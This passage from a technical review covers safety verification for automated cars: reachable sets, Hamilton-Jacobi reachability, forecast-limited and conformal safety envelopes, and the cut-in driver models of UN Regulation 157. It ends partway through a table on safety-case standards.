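Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that their program drives more cautiously than people, especially in dense traffic, where the reachable sets leave little free space. The Munich group limits this problem by verifying only the first part of each plan and a short escape. The rest of the plan may conflict with what other road users could do, but it often becomes safe once new measurements rule out some of those possibilities.

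A shorter escape requires harder braking, though. A car traveling at 13.9 m/s needs 3.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², and 7 seconds if it brakes at 2 m/s². Doubling the time quadruples the distance that other vehicles can gain by accelerating, so a gentler escape is much harder to find. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. Passengers may therefore have to choose between rare hard braking and a car that often does not proceed.

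The 33 rejections caused by missing right-of-way rules show how much the method depends on its list of rules. Without those rules, the sets were too large and included oncoming cars turning in front of the BMW. Adding a rule that drivers often break makes the sets too small. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025), in *No More Traffic Tickets*, argue that developers should state traffic rules explicitly in one place instead of scattering them through the software. That would at least let regulators see which behavior the verifier does not account for. Pek and Althoff want authorities to define legal safety first. Manufacturers could then certify the verifier against that definition.

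The physical limits matter just as much, and they vary widely across the group's papers. The maximum acceleration for other vehicles was 5 m/s² in the BMW tests, 8 m/s² in the simulations by Pek and colleagues, and 12 m/s² in the language-model study. A car traveling at 13.9 m/s needs 7 meters less to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 5 m/s². Many cars can brake that hard on a dry road, so an escape verified with the lower limit could end in a collision.

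The assumed braking of the ego vehicle has a similar effect. In the reinforcement-learning study, every vehicle can brake at 11.5 m/s² and the response time is 0.32 seconds, so a car following another at 30 m/s needs a gap of less than 10 meters. If the ego vehicle could brake at only 6 m/s², it would need about 45 meters. Krasowski and colleagues recommend testing whether the modeled limits cover recorded behavior, which can reveal limits that are too low.

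The verifier can allow for known measurement errors by starting with a larger set. If another car's speed is uncertain by 1 m/s, for example, its set extends 3 meters further in each direction after three seconds. The 18 rejections due to uncertainty show that this can make the ego vehicle brake more often. A car that the sensors have missed has no reachable set, so an escape may lead into it. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view. The 2018 paper on occlusions applies the same inductive proof to traffic that is hidden or out of sensor range, but this does not cover a vehicle in plain view that the sensors fail to detect.

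## Narrowing the worst case with a learned forecast

The Munich group keeps its reachable sets small by assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules. Other researchers shrink the sets with a learned forecast instead. If a car is slowing for a turn, for instance, they leave out the positions it could reach only by accelerating hard. This relaxing use of the forecast lets the ego vehicle move more freely but leaves it unprotected against a driver who does something the forecast left out.

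### States from which another car can force a collision

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the combinations of relative position, heading and speed from which another car could force a collision, whatever the ego vehicle did.

Let ℓ(x) be the distance between the cars in situation x, with negative values if they overlap. The value V(x) is the smallest distance they will ever reach if the ego vehicle does its best to stay away and the other car does its best to collide. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, use a version that advances in short time steps:

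V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) }.

The ego vehicle's controls are u, the other car's are d, and x′ is the situation one step later. The computer starts with V equal to ℓ and applies the formula backward in time until the values stop changing. The unsafe set contains every situation in which V(x) is zero or less.

Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 30 m/s behind a car traveling at 25 m/s, neither can change lanes, and both can brake at up to 8 m/s². The unsafe set then contains every gap shorter than 17.2 meters, the difference between their braking distances. That distance is the RSS following distance with a response time of zero. If the ego vehicle holds its speed for half a second before braking, it needs another 15 meters, so a model that leaves out the delay makes the unsafe set much too small.

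### A worst-case check under a learned planner

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) puts such a check underneath a planner that uses a predictive model of the other driver. The planner updates its path about three times a second, and the controller that follows the path checks V a hundred times a second. When V falls below a small buffer, the controller may use only commands that keep V from falling further, even if the other driver does the worst possible thing. Within that limit, it stays as close to the plan as it can. This is checking use, because Leung and colleagues calculated V from physical limits, not from the forecast.

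They tested it on a full-scale car at Stanford in a maneuver that resembles traffic at a motorway ramp, where two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a short distance. The average speed was about 8 m/s. The other car was virtual, and the person driving it with a joystick sometimes swerved blindly toward the test car. The test car avoided a collision by swerving and braking, less violently than a version that switched to the strongest evasive maneuver. In a separate simulation, they replaced the check with a forecast that the other car would keep its heading and speed. The other car instead curved toward the ego vehicle, and the two collided.

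The guarantee did not hold strictly even with the worst-case check. V fell below zero in all the experiments, in one case from about 0.5 meters to −0.3 meters within a few tenths of a second. At −0.3 meters, the other car could in theory have forced a 30-centimeter overlap. Leung and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to their model, which let the ego vehicle change its steering angle instantly, although the real car needs about two seconds to turn its wheels from one extreme to the other. A buffer of more than half a meter might have given the steering time to catch up, but it would also have prevented the lane swap, because the cars started with V at about 0.5.

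A more accurate model would take a lot of computation. The paper's model describes each situation with seven numbers, and its table of about 10 million entries took 70 hours to calculate. Halving the spacing in all seven dimensions would multiply the number of entries by 128. The method also covers only one other car at a time.

The time between control steps causes a similar problem. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) points out that a vehicle can be just outside the unsafe set at one step and inside it at the next, when the filter can no longer prevent a collision. The paper's method therefore enlarges the set that triggers the filter by the most the vehicle could move toward danger in one step.

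The worst-case check can also be too cautious. Leung and colleagues found that another car could make the ego vehicle swerve just by driving slightly off-center in its own lane.

### Limiting the other car's assumed controls

In *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) try to reduce this caution by limiting what the other car can do in the calculation. They define six driving modes, each with its own limits on acceleration and turning rate: slowing down, holding speed, speeding up, turning left, turning right and driving around a roundabout. They calculate an unsafe set for each mode in advance, plus one that uses the car's full physical limits.

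While driving, the software forecasts the other car's path, identifies which of the six modes the path fits, and looks up the unsafe set for that mode. If the path fits none of them, the software falls back on the full physical limits. This fallback gives little protection against prediction errors, because a confident but wrong forecast will usually fit one of the modes.

Li and colleagues derived the limits from 4,276 predicted actions at a T-intersection and a roundabout, not from recorded driving. A maneuver that the predictor never forecasts therefore does not widen the limits of any mode.

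Suppose the forecast lowers the front car's assumed maximum braking from 8 m/s² to 2 m/s². The required gap shrinks from 17.2 meters to 2.1 meters, so the ego vehicle may drive 10 meters behind. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² after all, the ego vehicle hits it two seconds later at a relative speed of 5 m/s (18 km/h), even if the ego vehicle brakes equally hard without delay.

Li and colleagues simulated three pairs of routes in each location, running each pair 10 or 20 times. The table shows the total number of times the two cars came very close and the change in the ego vehicle's average deviation from its planned path.

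| Safety check | Within 0.5 m | Within 1 m | Average deviation compared with full limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 55 | Not reported |
| Full physical limits | 1 | 2 | – |
| Limits from the forecast | 2 | 4 | 15 to 37% smaller on five routes, 69% larger on one |

On the one route that was an exception, the ego vehicle avoided the other car by moving toward the curb. A second check, which guards against hitting curbs, then pushed it farther off course.

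These results don't cover wrong forecasts, because the simulated driver always did what the predictor had forecast. The ego vehicle's target speed was also only 2 m/s, little more than walking pace. The Cruise crash illustrates the risk of a wrong forecast. The Prius went straight, and if the software had put it in the right-turn mode, the unsafe set would probably have left out most of the path it took.

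Li and colleagues state the guarantee as a probability:

p(safe) = p(forecast) × p(mode).

If the predictor gives its forecast a 90 percent probability and the path has an 80 percent probability of belonging to the chosen mode, the guarantee is 72 percent. An overconfident predictor directly inflates this figure. The guarantee also assumes perfect measurements and a perfect model of both cars.

*Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) lets designers choose how much of the other driver's possible behavior to leave out of the safety check. The software estimates how willing that driver is to give way and assigns a probability to each of several acceleration limits. It then combines the unsafe sets for these limits until their total probability exceeds a chosen level. For example, if three limits have probabilities of 70,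 20 and 10 percent and the level is 85 percent, the software protects against the first two and ignores the third. At a level of 100 percent, it protects against all three, as a worst-case check would.

### Widening the set when a driver surprises the model

A forecast-limited set would be safer if it grew as soon as the forecast began to fail. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed a way to do this, using a small drone flying near a walking person. The drone's model predicts that the person will head for a known destination, and the drone tracks how well that prediction explains each step they take. When someone walks around a coffee spill that is missing from the model, the drone's confidence in the model falls and the predicted positions spread out.

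The researchers replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people in simulation. Around the spill, the adaptive drone usually stayed farther from the person than drones with fixed high or low confidence did, and it arrived sooner. The software only approximates the collision probability, using the risk at the riskiest single moment of the planned flight in place of the risk over the whole flight. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic but expect frequent replanning to make up for it.

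Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied the idea to driving. They used Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts a driver's acceleration and turning rate as a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ. Their software divides Σ by β, a measure of confidence in the forecast. A β of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and the lowest value they allow, 0.03, makes the curve 5.8 times as wide.

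The software weighs two hypotheses, that the forecast deserves full confidence or the lowest confidence. After each observed action, it updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule:

new belief in β ∝ old belief in β × probability density of the observed action under β.

It then averages the two values of β, weighted by these beliefs. Between observations, it moves each belief slightly back toward 50 percent so that older observations count less.

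The table applies the rule to a single control, such as acceleration. It shows how many times wider the predicted range becomes after one observation, depending on how far the action was from the forecast and how much confidence the software assigned to the forecast beforehand.

| Distance from forecast, in standard deviations | Initial belief in forecast 50% | Initial belief in forecast 95% |
|---|---|---|
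| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 3.7 |

If the forecast has been right for a while, even an action three standard deviations from the forecast barely widens the range. A second deviation of the same size would widen it to 2.9 times the original. So the set grows most slowly when a driver who has behaved predictably suddenly does something else, which is how many crashes begin.

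Nakamura and Bansal simulated two scenes based on nuScenes, a set of recordings from cars in city traffic. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the right-hand lane, and in the other, a driver ran a stop sign. The ego vehicle approached both at 21 m/s. The table shows how far the vehicle was from its stop line when the software detected a possible collision.

| Scene | Original forecast | Confidence-aware forecast |
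|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 10.5 m | 52.5 m |
| Stop sign | 5.8 m | 47.8 m |

Even at the maximum braking rate of 10 m/s², stopping from this speed takes 22 meters, so the ego vehicle crashed in both scenes when it used the original forecast. With the confidence-aware forecast, it had two more seconds and stopped while braking at less than 5 m/s².

This is a large improvement on trusting the forecast, but the researchers picked two scenes in which they expected the predictor to fail and tuned the lowest confidence value by hand on those same scenes. They did not measure how often the wider set would cause needless braking in ordinary traffic, or compare it with a worst-case set.

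The set also has no stated probability of containing the driver's true path. At full confidence, it allows only for actions in the middle 7.5 percent of the predicted bell curve. The set is wider than that figure suggests, because the calculation lets the driver hold the most extreme permitted action for the whole 3 seconds. But Nakamura and Bansal chose 7.5 percent to make the sets look similar to those of the original predictor, not to reach a particular level of safety.

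The method needs evidence before it can react. The nuScenes recordings give positions every half second, during which a car traveling at 21 m/s covers more than 10 meters. Some wrong forecasts also cannot be detected until it is too late. If the software predicts that the gray car will leave its lane in two seconds, the car can stay in its lane for the next second without contradicting the forecast.

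*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses a model in which each driver responds to the other. The software estimates how closely a person is following this model and restricts that person's assumed controls only to that extent. On recorded traffic, it was less cautious than traditional worst-case checks. This software, too, needs time to detect that a driver has stopped responding to the ego vehicle.

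### Calibrating a forecast with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the size of a predicted region from the predictor's past errors. It works with any predictor and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. For a forecast of where a car will be in three seconds, the steps are as follows:

1. Train the predictor, and set aside n recorded cases that it did not see in training.
2. For each of these calibration cases, measure the distance between the predicted and the true position.
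3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 5 percent, and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the k-th.
5. For each new forecast, draw a circle with this radius around the predicted position.

With 99 calibration cases and a 5 percent miss rate, k is 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. Less accurate predictors get larger circles.

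The guarantee, as Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) state it in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, is

P(true outcome falls inside the region) ≥ 1 − α.

It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 errors, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1).

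The probability is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected, as well as over new cases. The one set they use may give higher or lower coverage. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage falls below 95 percent for about 44 percent of possible calibration sets, and below 90 percent for about one in 40. More cases narrow this spread.

The guarantee is also an average over situations. Suppose 2 percent of the cases contain a lane change. A region that captured 97 percent of lane-keeping cases and missed every lane change would still cover 95 percent of cases overall. Developers could calibrate lane changes separately, but they would need enough recorded examples, and the software would have to identify a new case as a lane change or lane keeping before the driver moves.

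Even 95 percent coverage is low for a safety envelope. If a car has 60 separate interactions an hour, about three drivers an hour would leave their predicted regions. Most of these misses are harmless, because the driver moves away from the ego vehicle or is far off. But if one in a thousand caused a crash, the car would crash about once every 333 hours.

Certifying a lower miss rate requires more calibration cases. With n cases, the method cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). For example, with 18 cases and a target of 5 percent, k is 19, but there are only 18 errors, so the region has to cover everything. At 60 interactions an hour, one miss in 1,000 hours is a miss rate of one in 60,000, which requires at least 59,999 calibration cases. Successive frames of the same encounter don't count as separate cases, because they are too similar.

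### When other drivers react to the ego vehicle

Exchangeability fails if the ego vehicle's behavior changes what other people do. Suppose developers calibrate the regions while the ego vehicle keeps a gap of 30 meters. The regions are large, so the planner increases the gap to 50 meters. More drivers then cut in, and the old calibration cases no longer represent the traffic around the car.

Recalibrating may not solve this, because new data produces new regions, which change the planner, which changes the traffic again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. It proposes changing the planner in rounds, each time enlarging the regions to allow for a limited change in other people's behavior.

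The rounds converge only if each change causes a smaller one. If leaving an extra meter changes other drivers' behavior enough to require another half meter, and that requires another quarter, the total approaches two meters. If each extra meter requires another 1.2 meters, the total grows without limit.

The size of the enlarged regions depends on how much behavior can change between calibration and deployment. If no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, 95 percent coverage falls to no less than 92 percent. But the 3-point limit is an assumption about how strongly drivers react, and the calibration data alone cannot confirm it. The method therefore again relies on the kind of behavioral limit that conformal prediction seemed to avoid. *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses the broader case in which traffic during deployment differs from the training data.

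*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also recalibrates in rounds and derives conditions under which the rounds converge. In simulations with two or three agents, the success rate was up to 9.6 percent higher than with other conformal methods, and the agents avoided collisions without becoming overly cautious. Real drivers vary more than simulated agents, and each round of recalibration on public roads would require a lot of driving with a planner whose regions are not yet correct.

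A safety filter can cause a similar shift in its own data. Tabbara and colleagues estimate V with a neural network because a full table would be too large for many systems. They measure how far the network overestimates safety in calibration cases and subtract a conformal margin from its output. The margin makes the filter take over earlier, so the system meets situations that differ from those in the calibration data. They therefore run the finished filter from newly drawn starting points and apply conformal prediction again, this time to whole runs. This works when the starting points resemble those the system will meet in use and the other drivers respond as they did in the test runs.

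### Recent safety filters and how researchers tested them

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) deals with a planner that proposes several maneuvers at once. Most filters take one proposed path and find the nearest safe one, so if a wall blocks that path, the car may stop at the wall even though another proposed path is open.

Their filter considers all the options together. Each candidate m has a weight α_m and a bell curve around its path, and the filter looks for the path x that minimizes

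−log Σ α_m N(x; μ_m, Σ_m),

subject to the limits on steering and speed and to the ban on collisions. Here N is the height of candidate m's curve at x. In plain terms, the filter picks the permitted path that the planner as a whole considers most likely. If the favorite is blocked, the best remaining path will usually lie near another candidate.

Jun and Joa simulated 100 parking scenarios with four possible destinations. In half of them, a wall blocked the planner's preferred side. The table shows how many runs reached a parking space when the filter's lookahead was 2 seconds.

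| Filter | Preferred side blocked | Preferred side open |
|---|---|---|
| Favorite maneuver only | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Each maneuver filtered separately | 0 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| All maneuvers together | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

None of the three filters caused a collision, so they differed only in whether the car got stuck. The combined filter needed about 80 milliseconds per step, just within the simulation's 100-millisecond time step. Filtering each maneuver separately took 237 to 351 milliseconds.

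The learned probabilities here rank the ego vehicle's options and do not loosen the collision limits, so this is a checking use. The method would suit a lane-change planner that can merge ahead of a car or behind it. But the test used only stationary obstacles, and finding a safe path at one step is not proven to guarantee one at the next. A Munich-style verifier solves this second problem by keeping an escape maneuver available. Jun and Joa name backup maneuvers and moving obstacles as future work.

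The filter by Sahin and colleagues is the most physically realistic of the recent ones. A neural network estimates V for a car near the limit of its tires' grip, taking the shape of the track and the assumed friction as inputs. In simulation, one network kept the car within the edges of 11 tracks that were not in its training data, and the car was at most 0.09 m/s slower than with networks trained for those tracks. On a full-scale car, the filter kept the car within the lateral limits in every session, including those in which a professional driver deliberately approached them.

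Sahin and colleagues call their network uncertified because its estimate of V may be wrong. The software may overestimate the road's grip when it uses the friction input, the same risk that comes with the driving-condition regions Koopman and colleagues proposed.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use a network to estimate from camera images how likely a car is to stay on its track, and calibrate the estimate with conformal methods. The estimate serves only as a warning, but a separate filter could use it to act earlier.

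| Work | Test | What the vehicle had to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Sahin and colleagues | Simulation and full-scale car | Leaving the track |
| Jun and Joa | Simulated parking | Stationary obstacles |
| Borquez | Simulated small robot car | Stationary obstacles |
| Mao and colleagues | Simulated racing car and small physical cars | Leaving the track |
| Binny | Simulation | Two or three interacting agents |

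None of these tests put a full-scale car among other drivers. The older experiment by Leung and colleagues comes closer, but its other car was virtual or a small remote-controlled model.

### What a narrower set gains and gives up

The measured gain in efficiency is modest. Li and colleagues reduced the deviation from the planned path by 15 to 37 percent on most of their routes, using forecasts that were always right. In the language-model study from Munich, full reachable sets eliminated the collisions with little loss in distance traveled. The gain may be larger in dense traffic, where a worst-case set can leave the vehicle no way forward, but none of these studies measured it in dense traffic on real roads.

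A worst-case set protects the ego vehicle from anything the other car can physically do, as long as the model of both cars is correct and the ego vehicle starts outside the unsafe set. The narrower sets give weaker guarantees.

| Method | What the protection depends on | What happens if the driver does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Limits from the forecast | The driver stays in the predicted mode | No protection until the forecast changes |
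| Confidence-aware set | The driver stays in a range that grows after surprises | Protection returns after a delay, perhaps too late |
| Conformal region | New traffic resembles the calibration data | An accepted miss, at a known average rate |

Conformal prediction has the easiest error rate of the three to assess, because its miss rate is explicit and developers can check it against new recordings. That makes it useful in a planner, which can tolerate a few misses an hour if an independent check catches them, but much less suitable as the final safeguard.

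Designers can also use the same methods to enlarge a safety envelope. A rule-based set does not account for a driver running a stop sign until that driver visibly breaks the rule. The confidence-aware set of Nakamura and Bansal began to grow as soon as the car moved forward. An ego vehicle that must avoid both sets keeps the full protection of the rule-based one and may get an earlier warning of drivers who ignore the rules.

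## The motorway cut-in test and the standards for stated assumptions

A safety envelope that permits normal driving depends on limits that someone has chosen for other drivers' behaviour. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is one of the few laws that put numbers on such limits. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and ask the driver to take over when they cannot continue. The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to the regulation, which took effect in January 2021. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. An amended version from January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h and adds rules for lane changes.

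The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. The regulation quantifies this standard with a basic formula and two models of such a driver.

### How the regulation decides which cut-ins are preventable

The basic formula applies when a slower car cuts in and holds its speed. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed difference. The system must avoid a crash if

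time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v is the speed difference in m/s. The formula allows 0.35 seconds for the system to respond and assumes braking at 6 m/s². The clock starts when the other car's front tire is 0.3 meters past the lane marking, and the car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that.

The competent and careful driver model, called the driver model below, can only brake. It works as follows:

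1. It ignores the other car until the car's center is more than 0.375 meters from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that much.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

The fuzzy safety model describes a driver who anticipates. "Fuzzy" means that it rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of classifying a situation as safe or unsafe. It first checks whether the other car is moving sideways toward the ego vehicle's path and would arrive before the ego vehicle has passed. If so, it calculates one rating for the case where the other car brakes at 7 m/s² and one for the case where it holds its speed. A rating is 0 if the ego vehicle could avoid a crash by braking comfortably at 4 m/s², and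 1 if it could not avoid one even by braking at 6 m/s². The model brakes gently when there is danger only if the other car brakes, and harder when a crash is likely even if the other car holds its speed. It responds after 0.75 seconds.

If a model crashes in simulation, the cut-in counts as unpreventable for that model. Under the regulation, automated systems should avoid some of these crashes anyway, because computers can react faster than people.

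### One cut-in, step by step

Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 30 m/s in the middle lane. A car traveling at 15 m/s in the right-hand lane starts to pull out 40 meters ahead, moving sideways at 1 m/s. Both cars are 2 meters wide and start in the middle of lanes 3.75 meters wide. The table follows the driver model.

| Time | What happens | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The other car starts moving sideways | 40.0 m |
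| 0.38 s | It leaves the normal wandering zone | 34.4 m |
| 0.78 s | The driver model recognizes the risk | 28.4 m |
| 1.18 s | The other car's tire is 0.3 m past the marking | 22.4 m |
| 1.53 s | The driver model starts braking | 17.1 m |
| 2.13 s | Braking reaches 7.6 m/s² | 8.6 m |
| 3.06 s | The cars collide at a relative speed of 5.6 m/s (20 km/h) | 0 m |

Under this model, the crash is unpreventable. It is also unpreventable under the basic formula, which requires the system to avoid a crash only if the time to collision at the lane marking is more than 1.6 seconds. Here it is 1.49 seconds. Both would require the system to avoid the crash if the car had started to pull out at least about 42 meters ahead.

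The fuzzy safety model starts braking 0.75 seconds after the other car begins to move sideways, twice as early as the driver model. It avoids the collision without braking harder than 6 m/s², so the same crash counts as preventable under this model. The regulation states only that "guidance can be taken" from the two models, so the choice of model can determine whether a system passes.

An envelope can do better than the driver model here. In the earlier cut-in example, the RSS sideways distance became unsafe after about a third of a second. A system that started braking at 6 m/s² half a second later would need a starting gap of only about 31 meters.

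The specific cut-in rules also leave out a dangerous case. In the earlier example, a car pulled out 20 meters ahead at 25 m/s and then braked at 8 m/s². The basic formula doesn't apply, because it assumes the other car holds its speed. Another paragraph requires the system to cope with full braking by the car ahead, but not if a cut-in has just reduced the gap below the minimum following distance. The ego vehicle was traveling at 30 m/s and would cover 20 meters in two-thirds of a second, so this exception would almost certainly apply, leaving only the general duty to avoid preventable collisions.

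### Four models tested on recorded cut-ins

Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared the fuzzy safety model, which they had developed at the European Commission's research center, with the basic formula, the driver model and RSS. They took the 99 most severe cut-ins from the highD recordings, in which the time to collision fell to 5 seconds or less. In simulation, each model replaced the driver who had been cut off. The real drivers had avoided every crash, so a model that crashed had wrongly classified a preventable cut-in as unpreventable.

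They also tested the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in their neighboring lanes, so any braking for the neighbor was unnecessary.

| Model | Collisions avoided in 99 cut-ins | Pairs with needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 85 | 0 |
| Driver model | 90 | 3 |
| RSS | 99 | 786 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 99 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins where the basic formula or the driver model crashed, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². They had anticipated the cut-in and slowed down early. A regulation that treats such crashes as unpreventable would let a system perform worse than ordinary drivers.

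The fuzzy safety model braked needlessly in 6.5 percent of pairs, 20 times as often as RSS, but it usually braked gently. RSS braked hard whenever it braked, and hard braking is more likely to surprise a driver behind.

The driver model may be somewhat better than this test suggests. Mattas and colleagues made it wait until the other car had moved a fixed 0.72 meters beyond the wandering zone. Under the 2023 text, it waits 0.4 seconds, however far the car moves in that time. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the tested version reacts about a third of a second later, which would have lost it almost 5 meters in the example above.

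The RSS results also depend on how the researchers set up RSS. Their version brakes for a car that cuts in, whereas the basic RSS rules restrict only sideways motion in that case. They also assumed that cars might accelerate sideways at 1 m/s², five times Intel's limit. With these values, the original RSS formula requires 1.43 meters between two cars driving straight ahead. Cars centered in adjacent 3.75-meter lanes are 1.75 meters apart, so a drift of about 30 centimeters toward the other car can trigger hard braking.

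In additional simulated cut-ins, RSS sometimes caused a crash by braking. When a much slower car starts to drift over just ahead, the ego vehicle may be able to pass before the car reaches its lane. If the step-by-step example started with a gap of 10 meters instead of 40, the ego vehicle would be past the other car after 1.3 seconds, and the sideways gap would take 1.75 seconds to close. Braking would keep the ego vehicle alongside the other car. The fuzzy safety model avoids this mistake by predicting that the other car will keep its sideways speed. If the car then moves over faster, the ego vehicle has lost time it could have used to brake.

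### Near-crashes and calibration

Everyday recordings contain few emergencies, so *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both driver models on 38 near-crashes. The events came from an American study that fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. The researchers removed each driver's evasive braking from the reconstruction and let a model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 cut-ins ended in a crash.

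The driver model typically braked half a second later than the real driver, and it crashed in three of the events. In all three, the other car moved over quickly, and the model's delay is the same for a fast cut-in as for a slow one. The fuzzy safety model avoided every crash but typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the real driver. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

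Olleja and colleagues think the drivers in their sample were average or slightly riskier than average, and two-thirds were under 35. A model of a careful driver should therefore do at least as well as these drivers. If the model brakes too early, the test may class a crash as preventable when no human could have prevented it. The test is then stricter than the regulation intends, which is the safer error as long as systems do not pass by braking every time a nearby vehicle wobbles in its lane.

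Mattas and colleagues cite a study that calibrated RSS on 200 recorded cut-ins from Shanghai. It, too, found that drivers predicted danger and acted early, unlike the driver model.

Calibration trades needless braking against late detection. If the RSS version in the four-model comparison used Intel's limits for sideways acceleration and braking, the required sideways gap between cars driving straight would fall from 1.43 to 0.44 meters, and much of the needless braking would probably disappear. But a car moving over slowly, at 0.5 m/s, would trigger the envelope about 1.4 seconds later. Recorded cut-ins help in choosing between such settings because they show how cars move sideways before a lane change.

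### Forecasts in the lane-change rules

Regulation 157 requires forecasts when the automated car itself changes lanes. The system may start the lane change procedure, which begins with the turn signal, if enough space in the target lane is "expected to become available shortly". It may cross the lane marking only if it expects the relevant area to stay free throughout the maneuver. This includes checking whether a car two lanes over might move into the same space, based on that car's turn signal and motion and the surrounding traffic.

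In the motorway example, the ego vehicle could therefore signal because it expects the gray car to leave, but it could not cross the line while the gray car is there. If its sensors cannot detect the turn signal of a vehicle in the relevant area, it generally has to wait unless that vehicle's motion clearly poses no conflict. The ego vehicle can use a forecast to rule out a lane change into a free space, but not to justify one into an occupied space. This is close to checking use, although the regulation does not require a separate safety layer.

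### Stating assumptions without fixing their values

Regulation 157 fixes values for a narrow set of situations. The engineering standard IEEE 2846-2022 is broader and lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include in common situations, such as following a car or driving beside one, but does not set their values. These assumptions include how hard the car ahead may brake, how quickly a vehicle alongside may accelerate sideways and how long others take to respond. Hasuo notes that supporters of RSS have promoted its use in standards work, notably on IEEE 2846.

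Two companies can therefore both follow the standard and keep very different distances. The table shows the RSS following distance at 30 m/s for four published assumptions about the front car's maximum braking. In each case, the ego vehicle has a response time of 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 6 m/s².

| Front car's assumed maximum braking | Where the value comes from | Required gap |
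|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | RSS in the four-model comparison | 20 m |
| 7 m/s² | Fuzzy safety model in Regulation 157 | 31 m |
| 8 m/s² | Hasuo's RSS example | 39 m |
| 10 m/s² | The Karlsruhe lane-change policy | 50 m |

The RSS proof holds for every row as long as the front car stays within the assumed limit. Mattas and colleagues simulated the front car braking suddenly, and the car using RSS crashed in a few high-speed cases where the front car braked much harder than the assumed 6 m/s².

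Regulators are better placed than manufacturers or courts to set the values, because the same values would then apply to every manufacturer and because the values also determine who is at fault. Manufacturers know their own brakes and sensors best, but they benefit from assuming that others brake gently, because their cars can then follow more closely and change lanes more often. Courts could judge the values only after somebody has been hurt in a crash. Regulators could still set different values for different countries or weather.

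The values in regulations are partly negotiated. The document index in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists papers that associations of carmakers and their suppliers submitted in July 2021 on their "concerns" with a proposed performance model and on feasible braking rates. Industry's involvement is reasonable given its expertise, but it is a good reason to publish the evidence for each value. Olleja and colleagues point out that Regulation 157 gives no sources for the values in its driver model.

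### From fixed tests to safety cases

A cut-in test covers one maneuver, and nobody could write such a test for every situation a driverless car might meet. The newest UN rules therefore depend more on the manufacturer's safety argument. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The draft of these rules kept the competent and careful human driver as the minimum standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

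The rules are not yet in force as a UN regulation. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, countries have six months to object to the proposed Regulation 185. If more than a fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it takes effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. GRVA's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the UN working party was still drafting guidance on how to interpret the requirements.

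*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several standards that engineers can use when building a safety case. The table adds an example of a lane-change problem for each standard.

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
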